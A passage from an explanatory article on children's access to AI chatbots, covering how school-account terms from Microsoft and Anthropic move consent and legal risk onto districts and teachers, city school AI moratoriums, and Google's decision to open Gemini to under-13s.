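School accounts also move work and legal risk from the company to the school. Under Microsoft's version of the standard, when the company handles data on a district's behalf, the district must obtain any parental consent that the law requires for children under 13, or turn the product off for them. The district also keeps the age records and chooses the settings. This makes sense because the school, unlike the company, knows its students. But a small district may have nobody with the time or training to do this work well.

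Anthropic's K-12 terms go further, requiring the customer to judge whether Claude's answers are suitable before using or sharing them, and to promise that it has authority to give Anthropic student data. If someone sues Anthropic over data that the customer supplied, the customer generally has to defend the company and pay any judgment. An addendum softens this for public schools in states that forbid such promises, but it doesn't cover teachers who sign up on their own. Read literally, the terms could make a teacher who uploads a class list personally responsible for Anthropic's legal costs. Anthropic seems very unlikely to pursue a teacher this way, and it should change the terms to rule it out.

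If protecting students were the only purpose of these accounts, we would expect the company to keep more of this risk, since it can afford lawyers and safety tests that a school can't. The unions did shift some of the risk back to companies. Microsoft, for example, has to defend the AFT and the academy if a school or user sues them over Microsoft's educational products.

### Students still have phones

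Most American teenagers already use chatbots, and a school account doesn't control the ones on their phones. A student who finds the classroom version dull can use a consumer chatbot after school. Axios reported that Los Angeles's moratorium covers only school devices.

Schools also can't keep AI entirely off their own devices. Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford, told Klein that generative AI is "hard to disentangle" from other software. It is now part of presentation programs, translation tools and Google Search, which summarises its results with AI by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with these summaries, but they appear at the top of the page, where students can't avoid reading them.

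Kelly Clancy, a New York mother who leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, calls this "a lazy argument" for not trying. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Large districts have some of this power, since a company that wants New York's business can't ignore the city's rules.

A school is responsible for what it asks students to do. If a teacher sets homework that requires ChatGPT, a 12-year-old has to lie about their age or fall behind. An account provided by the school, or homework that needs no AI, removes that pressure. Neither protects a teenager who confides in a companion chatbot outside school, so neither can replace age limits on consumer products.

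The phone objection may still determine how long the bans last. Both cities blocked ChatGPT soon after its launch in late 2022 and had changed course by August 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. This time, New York has arranged to study the results before deciding what to do next.

### Google opens Gemini to younger children

Most of the decisions described so far narrowed minors' access, but Google has widened it. In May 2025, it told parents it would open Gemini to children under 13 whose accounts they manage through Family Link. It said it would not train its models on these children's data, and warned that Gemini could make mistakes and might show children content their parents wouldn't want them to see.

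Google invited younger children to use its chatbot when it was already a defendant in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, so fear of similar lawsuits doesn't explain the decision well. Google may have thought that a parent's approval would shift some responsibility to the family. That approval also deals with COPPA's consent requirement.

The commercial explanation is more convincing, because a child who learns to use Gemini at nine may keep using it for decades. But Google can also defend the decision as protective, because many children under 13 use chatbots anyway and a supervised account at least gives them the filters meant for children.

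Whether that is an improvement depends on the filters, which still let some unsuitable material through, and on how closely parents supervise. Few parents will follow Common Sense Media's advice to sit with their child every time. A parent who turns on Gemini at home does so with a switch in an app, without the administrator, contract and classroom teacher that a school has.
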